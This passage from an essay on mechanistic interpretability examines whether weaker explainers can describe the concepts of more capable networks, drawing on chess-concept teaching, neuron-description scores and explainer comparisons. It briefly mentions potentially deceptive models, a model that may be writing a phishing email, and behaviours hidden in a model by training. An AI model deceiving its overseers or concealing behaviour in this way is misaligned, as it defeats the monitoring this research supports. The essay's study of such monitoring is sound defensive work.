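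Schut and colleagues struggled to put this concept into words. They wrote that it seems to use tactical motifs that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, and warned that this might not capture its depth. Like "organic chemistry" for the hypothetical chemistry feature, this description is too broad, because it would also fit many positions where the concept is absent. They also related the concept to familiar ones, and found that it tends to go with gaining space and recapturing pieces. So the researchers may have passed on a concept they could not state, by teaching it through the program's own examples.

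A network that could use language might do more of the teaching itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should work out what its user knows and adjust its explanations over a long conversation. They imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, names a new concept, and designs puzzles to teach it. Its explanations would be learner-specific in Pfau's sense. The approach depends on the network's cooperation, however, and Kim and colleagues say other methods may be better for high-stakes work on potentially deceptive models.

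### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

People might be unable to learn some concepts, however much teaching they get. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects a network's computation but people are fundamentally unable to understand it. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people may come to understand it through good explanations or hard work.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. In both versions, people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

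Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour. If most of a network's important concepts were alien, researchers could find the parts and measure their effects but never understand what the parts were doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They ask others to define it properly and prove or refute it, and say that a convincing case against even the weak version should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

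Such a case would have to show that a concept is vital to a network's behaviour and that nobody could ever understand it. The second is very hard to establish. If all four grandmasters had failed, a defender could say that they needed more time or a better teacher. The more promising counterexample is a component like interstice's sum of 20,000 features, if someone could prove it has no shorter form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a series of observations incomprehensible if it has no regularities to compress. But a defender could reply that such a component contains no explanatory knowledge, and so falls outside the principle. Until someone defines "explanatory knowledge" and the complexity class, it is hard to say what would refute the conjecture.

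Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper ones. This suggests that the deeper layers represent positions differently from how people do. It doesn't show that people couldn't learn these representations, and Schut and colleagues found the concepts they taught people in AlphaZero's final layers.

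The strong version of the principle resembles the fixed-threshold view and places people above the threshold already. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But the principle covers only networks in the right complexity class, and a far more capable network might belong to a higher one. Even if people can understand every network, a small language model used as an explainer may not be able to.

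### How much of the premise survives

Premise 1 still holds if an explainer can learn a concept, because it requires only that the explainer be able to form the concept. The grandmasters' results are instead evidence against premise 2, since they suggest that a weaker mind can form some of a stronger network's concepts. But these grandmasters are the best players in the world, so their results are only weak evidence that an explainer far below the network's level could do the same.

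Descriptions by role conflict with premise 1. The colour-blind scientist does not need the concept of red to report correctly that her component makes the network call fruit "ripe". She can also use her pixel rule to predict when the component is active. But the report and the rule work only because they are stated in terms she understands, ripeness and numbers respectively. A true report that an AlphaZero concept makes the program more likely to move a bishop to g5 in one position would not enable a player to find the right move in the next position.

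Premise 1 is therefore too strong. An explainer doesn't need the network's own concept, but it does need a rule that it and its readers can apply, and that picks out the same cases or predicts the same effects. For the imagined chemistry feature, a weaker explainer with a table of the right measurements for each reaction might find such a rule. If it had only the names of the reactions, it would be in the same position as the scientist with her grey prints.

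## Whether stronger networks have parts that are harder to describe

Premise 2 of the argument for a matching explainer is that a more capable network contains components whose concepts a weaker explainer cannot form. The obvious test is to apply the same explainer to larger and larger networks and see whether its explanation scores fall. The premise predicts that they will, but scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to difficult concepts.

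### OpenAI's result from 2023

Alongside their work on GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues tested how explanation scores change with the size of the target network. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and their explainer, GPT-4, had perhaps a thousand times as many. The scores "plummet" as the target grows, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the work by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). Within a single network, neurons in later layers also scored lower than neurons in early ones.

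OpenAI suggested that the technique may work poorly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. It also gave two reasons a short description of a neuron might fail. The neuron might respond to many unrelated concepts, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Only the second would support premise 2, but a low score could result from either.

The explainer's capability is another reason to doubt that unfamiliar concepts caused the fall. The explainer, GPT-4, was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so no target was more capable than it. On the rising-threshold view and the plain form of the parity view, an explainer more capable than its target should succeed. On the fixed-threshold view, the target's size shouldn't matter. Unless an explainer has to be far more capable than its target, something else lowered the scores.

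### How mixing concepts lowers a score

Suppose a neuron is active only on French cities, and its description is "French cities". A good simulator predicts every activation, so the score is 1. Now suppose that in a larger network the same neuron is also active on tax law and bread recipes, but the explainer still writes "French cities". The simulator predicts the activations on cities correctly but wrongly predicts zero for tax law and bread recipes.

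If the neuron responds equally strongly to m concepts, each on its own share p of the tokens, and the description names one of them, the correlation is

r = √[(1 − mp) / (m(1 − p))]

When the concepts are rare, the score for m concepts is very close to 1/√m, which is 1 for one concept, 0.71 for two, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for nine. None of the nine concepts is harder to describe than French cities. An explainer that named all nine would score 1, but in the usual procedure it sees only a handful of examples, which may not cover them all, and has to give a short description.

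Scores would therefore fall with size if larger networks put more concepts into each neuron. That could happen if the number of concepts in a network grows faster than the number of neurons, but the 2023 scores alone can't show whether it does.

An experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that choosing neurons as the units to explain was part of the problem. In one layer, they searched for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulator's predictions, and repeated. As Atkinson and Feucht recount, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the same layer's neurons under the same method of explanation. Because the search favours directions that are easy to describe, it doesn't show that everything in the layer was easy to describe.

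Splitting up a neuron's activations also improves the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into separate meanings, group them, and revise each group's description against the real activations. The resulting descriptions matched the activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass.

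### People as the fixed explainer

People are a convenient fixed explainer because their general ability doesn't change from one target network to the next. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports an experiment that used people this way on nine vision networks. The researchers used psychophysics, which measures perception through people's responses to controlled stimuli. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, or roughly 85 units per network and 170 responses per unit.

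Neither network size nor training dataset size affected how interpretable the units were. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old, and the latest ones appeared to be harder. Since size made no difference, the decline probably came from other changes over that decade, such as new architectures. The researchers suggest that modern networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy.

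The flat result counts against the idea that size alone makes components harder to describe. It is weaker evidence about premise 2, because these networks mostly recognise things that people can already see and name, and on all three views people would be expected to explain such networks successfully.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 neuron descriptions and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a more recent argument about GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata recalls that researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible, though the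 smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. These are one expert's judgements of networks that the same expert trained, so they carry less weight than a controlled experiment, but they likewise suggest that size is not the problem.

### Networks designed to be easier to describe

If mixing concepts lowers scores, a network that can't mix them so freely should score higher with the same explainer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on small language models trained on children's stories. Their sparse model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each and, at every token, sets all but the eight most active neurons in each layer to zero.

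GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the contexts where the neuron was most active. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron was active or silent. The neuron was active in half of them, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse one | 1,024 | 0.605 |
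| Dense, as wide as the sparse one | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse network and the 1,024-neuron dense one predict text about equally well, yet their scores differ by 0.26, so equally capable networks can differ in how easy their neurons are to describe. Among the dense networks, the wider ones scored slightly higher, the opposite of the 2023 trend, although the margins of error for even the narrowest and widest nearly overlap.

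Korznikov and colleagues also measured the mixing directly. They trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. By the formula above, a description that named one of 150 equally strong and rare concepts would score 0.08. Sparsity reduces accuracy somewhat, but adding neurons can make up for the loss. A network with 8 active neurons needed only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to match the accuracy of one with 64 active. These results come from a model that writes children's stories, which is unlikely to contain a concept that GPT-4o-mini lacks.

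A different design had a similar effect on a family of larger models. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-2-style networks of several sizes with a design called CRATE, using a Mistral model as the explainer. The CRATE networks scored higher in almost every layer, and at every size their scores varied less from layer to layer. Their advantage was largest on random text, which suggests that their neurons more reliably stay inactive on irrelevant words. OpenAI had also found in 2023 that training the target with different activation functions (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its activation) improved the scores.

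The largest test of designed interpretability is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, from the company Guide Labs. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. They then placed a layer of concepts just before the network's output, so that each prediction is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. They trained networks with and without this layer across a thousandfold range of computing power.

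The concept layer made the networks slightly worse at predicting text, and this effect stayed about the same as they grew. All the interpretability measures improved as they grew. Larger networks predicted more accurately which concepts applied to a text and separated known concepts more clearly from unknown ones. They also routed more of each prediction through concepts rather than the remainder, and their internal directions for the concepts matched the human labels more closely. The final model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

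The remainder shrank as the network grew, whereas one would expect it to grow if larger networks had more content that resists labels. But the measures depend on a library that came from human documents. A concept missing from those documents would have no label, and a higher score on the labelled concepts would give no information about it. With 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B is also far from the kind of network that premise 2 is about.

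### Neurons in the largest current models

Most developers don't build their networks this way, so it matters whether ordinary networks have become harder to describe. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In the 2023 project, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

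Qwen3-32B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so the share went up with size. But the tools and the models writing the descriptions had also improved, so the comparison doesn't hold the explainer fixed. The figure also depends on how one counts weak activations and what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a single concept with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two or three.

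Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did mix unrelated concepts. Given only a description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes this a fairly easy test, for the same reason that "the word stop" scored well in EleutherAI's example.

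A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things can also turn out to have a single function if one looks at its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a prompt about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper. The automatic description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

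These findings undercut the view that most neurons in large networks are tangled, but premise 2 requires only that some neurons have concepts that are out of reach. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Some of these may be mixtures or noise, and others may stand for concepts that nobody has. An average score or a finding about the majority can't distinguish these cases, so the question is whether there is a way to describe an individual component whose concept is unfamiliar.

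### Describing a network one layer at a time

The sceptic in the 2023 dispute imagined a network in which every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 6 then depends on up to 64 inputs, and a neuron in layer 32 on up to 4.3 billion. Describing the layer-32 neuron directly in terms of the inputs would be hopeless. But someone who already understood layer 31 would only need to describe how two of its neurons combine, which is no harder than describing a layer-6 neuron in terms of layer 5.

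A hypothetical network takes a date as input, such as "29 February 1900", and checks it. Each of its components is either active (1) or inactive (0).

- In layer 1, A is active if the year divides by 4, B if it divides by 100, C if it divides by 400, and G if the day is 29 February. The network carries A and G up unchanged to the layers that need them.
- In layer 2, D is active if B is active and C is not.
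- In layer 3, E is active if A is active and D is not.
- In layer 4, F is active if G is active and E is not.

| Date | A | B | C | G | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 1900 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 29 February 2000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 February 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 29 February 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An explainer that saw only the dates that activate F might write "29 February", which is too broad, or "29 February in a year that doesn't divide by 4", which is wrong about 1900. The second description would pass most tests, because it fails on only 75 of the 10,000 years from 0 to 9999. An explainer working upwards would get F exactly right, even if it had never heard of a leap year. It would find that E is active on years that divide by 4, except those that divide by 100 but not by 400, and that F is active on 29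 February in years when E is inactive.

The same approach might work on the imagined chemistry feature. If the explainer could describe the features below it, perhaps in terms of charge, bond length and the size of nearby groups of atoms, it could describe the regularity as a combination of those features, even though chemists have no name for it.

Real networks meet some of the conditions for this. One condition is that a lower component has to mean the same thing wherever a higher one uses it. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so one can still interpret them.

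Each step also has to be simple. In a large network a neuron can draw on thousands of others, and if all of them matter, its description is the kind of unstructured sum that worried interstice in the discussion of Go. In small cases only a few matter. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse network completed the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons over its five layers were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Neurons in the lowest layer responded to words such as "for" and "something", others in the lowest two layers responded to a hungry character and to names, and those in the top three layers promoted verbs, including "eat". When the hunger neuron's activation was reversed and made five times as strong, "eat" became much less likely and "spin" and "wonder" more likely. In an ordinary language model, Arora and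 colleagues found small groups of neurons that carry out the separate steps of getting from a city to its state and from the state to its capital.

### Problems with the layered account

Errors in describing the lower layers carry over into descriptions of the higher ones. Suppose the explainer describes D as "years ending in 00" after seeing a few examples, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. It would then conclude that the network treats 2000 as an ordinary year and rejects 29 February 2000. Its descriptions of E and F would both be wrong, although it reasoned correctly at those steps.

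A larger network has more neurons to describe, so there is a greater chance that at least one description is wrong. If each description has a 95% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 11 neurons in the hunger example have correct descriptions is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. For 100 neurons at 99% each, it is 37%. These figures are pessimistic because not every mistake would matter, but tested descriptions are often worse than 95%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates in even the most confident descriptions from 2023. Newer ones are better but still lose information. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In a layered account, the activations predicted from one layer's descriptions become the input to the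 next, so these losses could build up.

Even without errors, the complete account may be too long for anyone to grasp. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in its prediction error within the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

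| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten words per neuron, an account of one token in the largest Gemma model would run to 2.9 million words, or about thirty novels. The account grows more slowly than the model, since the number of neurons needed increased twentyfold while Gemma's parameters increased a hundredfold. Its growth still supports something like the rising-threshold view, but for a different reason from premise 2. The explainer would need to keep track of more parts and judge which ones to leave out, but it would not need harder concepts.

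A narrower question can be answered with a much shorter explanation. The 2.9% limit applies when a model must keep nearly all of its abilities on every kind of text, whereas 11 neurons were enough for one prediction about Jack. A developer who asks why a model refused a particular request may need only a few hundred descriptions, and a weak explainer could write them if a person or an automatic method can identify which ones are needed.

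The remaining objection is that people could know every part and still not know what the network will do. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description only records a correlation, and could do very poorly on text unlike the text it was based on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same objection to Goodfire's results, and proposes testing the descriptions on patterns that the network must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. People have reason to trust a theory when it predicts what happens in new situations, and these are the situations where a developer most needs a warning.

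Accurate descriptions of individual components could also miss a danger that comes from their combination. A model might have one feature for urgent messages, another for the names of banks, and a third for requests to confirm personal details. Each label is accurate and harmless, and each feature is active in many honest emails. When all three are active while the model writes to a stranger, it may be writing a phishing email. The layered account would reveal this only if a higher-level component combined the three features or the explainer thought to look for the combination.

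Labels of single neurons are already useful for detecting harmful text and auditing models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that other training had hidden in a model. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, perhaps because a classifier can learn which combinations matter without anyone describing them.

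## Whether stronger explainers write better descriptions

Testing explainers of different ability on the same target can help show whether a weak explainer is the cause of low scores, which testing one explainer on larger and larger targets cannot do. If scores keep rising with the explainer's ability, the weaker explainers missed something that a better description could capture. If scores level off, the explainers beyond that point may all be good enough for that target.

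### GPT-4 and the contractors

Bills and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind in 2023. They varied the size of the model that described GPT-2 XL's neurons and also paid contractors to write descriptions. They reported that the average score rose with the explainer's capability, but that even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Atkinson and Feucht add that scores improved slowly with size.

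In the human baseline, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 had not reached the limit of the method. GPT-4 more likely lacked skill at the task than the necessary concepts, since GPT-2 XL probably has few concepts that GPT-4 lacks. OpenAI closed some of the gap without changing the model, by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its description and then revise the description in light of the neuron's activations.

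### Where the gains level off

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI compared three models and people as explainers of Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The models described more than 500 sparse autoencoder features, and people described 100.

Detection and fuzzing test how well a scorer model can identify what activates a feature using only the description. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test. The embedding score measures how well a small model can match the description to the right passages. Simulation is the correlation score from OpenAI's procedure, computed on only 100 features. The figures are medians.

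| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the median detection score by 0.04 and the median fuzzing score by 0.06. Switching from Llama 70B to Claude raised one score by 0.01 and lowered the other by 0.01. Half of the features scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing with Llama 70B, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.01 in a median over 500 features. The gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters is therefore probably real, while the difference between Llama 70B and Claude is indistinguishable from zero. Paulo and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a larger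 explainer tends to level off, though they noted that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it.

Llama 8B is about the size of the target, and its descriptions scored three-quarters of the way from a random description to Llama 70B's on fuzzing, and four-fifths of the way on detection. These figures may be unreliable, because Paulo and colleagues reported exactly the same medians and ranges on both measures when they separately tested Llama 8B as the scorer. If it did both jobs in one of these tests, some of its shortfall as an explainer may be due to worse scoring.

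Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, included an explainer smaller than the target. Six models described features of Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters, in tests that used 1,000 features from one layer. GPT-4o mini then evaluated the descriptions on four measures:

- For clarity, the evaluator writes new texts from the description. If P is the chance that such a text activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, clarity is |2P − 1|, which is 0 at chance and 1 at best.
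- Responsiveness makes the same comparison between existing texts that the evaluator judges to express the described concept and ones that it judges not to.
- Purity is high if the strongest activations come only from texts that express the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether amplifying the feature makes the target produce more text about the concept.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
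|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On every measure, the largest jump is between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter explainers, which are just below and just above the target in size. Purity rose by 0.26 between these two and by only 0.12 from the 3B model to GPT-4o, as the parity view predicts. But the 1B model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and it would presumably have the same trouble with any target, as the fixed-threshold view predicts. Results from a single target can't distinguish between the two views.

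The measures also level off at different points. From Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-4o, responsiveness rose by 0.02 and clarity by 0.07. A rough description is often enough to recognise the right texts, but writing a text that activates the feature takes a more exact one. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because texts about belts in general did not activate the feature.

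### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as explainers

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explainers had room to improve well beyond the level of GPT-4o mini on a demanding test. It covered two layers from each of three target models, with 300 features per layer. In its strictest measure, generative accuracy, a model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is based on how many activate the feature to more than half of its highest recorded activation. The table gives the percentages.

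| Target and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

On the two smaller targets, the newer models beat GPT-4o mini by 18 to 22 points and scored within about 3 points of each other. On Gemma-2-27B, they scored between 2 points below and 7 points above GPT-4o mini. Their advantage shrank on the larger target, the opposite of what one would expect if larger targets needed stronger explainers.

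Other differences could affect this comparison, however. The GPT-4o mini descriptions were the defaults on Neuronpedia, and He and colleagues don't say whether the newer models worked from the same prompts and examples. Such differences could matter a lot. On the features that Puri and colleagues studied, the descriptions already on Neuronpedia had a clarity of 0.43, and those from their own procedure 0.57. Gemma-2-27B's autoencoder also had 131,000 features, compared with 16,000 and 32,000 for the smaller targets, so its features may be narrower and harder to activate with a sentence. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when an autoencoder for the same layer had 65,000 features instead of 16,000. But Paulo and colleagues found that detection, a more forgiving measure, was higher with 131,000 features than with 16,000.

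Even GPT-5 made mistakes that did not come from missing concepts. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 described it as responding to third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s", and the sample sentence written from that description did not activate it at all. GPT-5 can certainly recognize the word and a film title, but the pattern it described, though present in its examples, was too broad.

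### How much the rest of the procedure matters

Part of the difference between two explainers may come from other choices in the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices on two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using between 100 and 267 features per condition. They swapped Gemini Flash for GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and in separate tests drew a new random set of activating examples, changed the collection of texts, or reworded the descriptions. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

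They asked how well each feature's score survived a change, using the intraclass correlation

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

The value is 1 when features have different scores and each keeps its score after the procedure changes, and near 0 when the new scores have little relation to the old ones.

| Measure | New explainer | New draw of examples |
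|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
| Simulation | 0.57 and 0.44 | −0.02 and −0.05 |
| Purity | 0.48 and 0.29 | −0.01 and −0.08 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 and 0.13 | 0.35 and 0.16 |

Except on fuzzing, changing the explainer affected the scores much less than drawing new examples did. For Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores. Average scores varied much less than the scores of individual features, so these results don't overturn the comparisons of averages by Paulo and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues. But a single run is poor evidence about whether a stronger explainer did better on a particular feature.

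The result also does not show that the explainer's ability is unimportant. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are both small, cheap models, so swapping one for the other tests little of the range of ability from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5. Gemini Flash also scored its own descriptions, which might have biased the scores in its favour.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little difference between two related models. Its explainers wrote descriptions in a restricted notation, with separate markers for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a category such as colours. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed by no more than noise, so the researchers used the cheaper model as both explainer and evaluator in their main experiments, on 100 features per layer in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Puri and colleagues found GPT-4o only 0.03 ahead of GPT-4o mini on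 clarity, and a smaller test could easily miss a gap of that size.

Changing the prompt helped at least as much as this. When Puri and colleagues put 20 worked examples in the prompt instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Paulo and colleagues raised fuzzing scores from 0.73 to 0.76 by showing the explainer 40 activating passages instead of 10, but 60 passages did no better than 40. The choice of passages can matter far more for a single feature. One of their features responds to "buffer" and also to "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer saw only the passages with the strongest activations, it mentioned only buffers, and detection accuracy was 0.74. When it saw passages from across the whole range of activations, it included the other words, and accuracy was 0.93. For another feature, related to food, the broader range of passages hid the pattern, and accuracy was 0.54 instead of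 0.89.

### What a plateau can mean

All three views of how much ability an explainer needs predict that scores will level off as explainers improve, but at different points. The fixed-threshold view predicts a plateau at the same explainer ability for every target. The rising-threshold view predicts one at an ability that increases with the target's but stays below it, and the parity view predicts one at the target's own ability. Scores could also level off for reasons that have nothing to do with the explainer's ability, and these have to be ruled out before a plateau can be taken as support for any of the three views.

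Scores may plateau because the measure has a ceiling. A scorer makes mistakes even with a perfect description, and one less capable than the explainer may misapply a subtle description. In the EleutherAI comparison, people scored 0.36 on simulation and the best model scored 0.30, so the models had not reached the ceiling of that measure. On detection and fuzzing, people did no better than Llama 70B, so the models may have reached the ceiling there. For Gemma-2-27B, He and colleagues built an explainer from the target model itself and trained it for the task. It reached 53.6% and 26.6%, well above GPT-5 and Claude, so better descriptions were possible there too.

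The examples given to an explainer may not show what a feature responds to. Puri and colleagues cleaned their texts in a way that removed line breaks. One of their features responds to line breaks, and the explainer, given only unrelated sentences, labeled it "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". A far more capable explainer would have had the same problem, because none of the examples contained a line break.

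Some components may have no short description, and these may include some of the most important ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders. In some whose features seemed, on existing measures, to have one meaning each, the features that contributed most to the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest. In the typical autoencoder they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, but an average that counts every feature equally gives them almost no weight.

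Average scores can also plateau while weaker explainers still fail on the components that premise 2 is about. Suppose that only a very capable explainer can form the concepts for 5% of a network's features, and that it raises the score on each of them from 0.5 to 0.8. The average over all features rises by 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, which is about the size of the differences that Paulo and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

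### The missing side of parity

Most of these explainers were already more capable than their targets. GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4o mini is far stronger than GPT-2 Small, and both explainers in the variance study are far stronger than Pythia-160M. Among the general-purpose explainers of known size in the comparisons since 2023, only Llama-3.2-1B in the FADE comparison is clearly smaller than its target, and only Llama-3.2-3B in the same comparison and Llama 8B in EleutherAI's are close to their target's size. These studies therefore contain few cases that could show whether explainers fail when they are less capable than their targets.

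A proper test needs every explainer to describe components of every target, with some explainers weaker and some stronger than each target. Suppose that explainers with abilities of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 describe targets with abilities of 20, 40 and 80. Suppose also that description quality plateaus once the explainer's ability reaches a threshold, which is either fixed at 20 or equal to half the target's ability. The table gives the weakest explainer that reaches the plateau in each case.

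| Target's ability | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

An experiment on only the first target could not distinguish a fixed threshold from parity, which is the problem with the FADE result. An experiment on only the second could not distinguish a fixed threshold from a rising one. The three hypotheses make different predictions for the third target, but an experiment can distinguish them only if it includes explainers with capabilities as low as 20 and as high as 80.

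Several precautions would make the result easier to interpret. Features of a larger target may score lower for every explainer, so the experimenters should compare where each target's curve flattens rather than how high it gets. They should tune a prompt for each explainer, since improving GPT-3.5's prompt once helped as much as switching to GPT-4. They should repeat each cell with several draws of examples, count format errors separately, and test descriptions both on texts that nearly fit and on random ones. They should also report the hardest features separately, because parity could hold only for those. Adding artificial components that follow a known rule would show whether an explainer missed a pattern known to have a short description.

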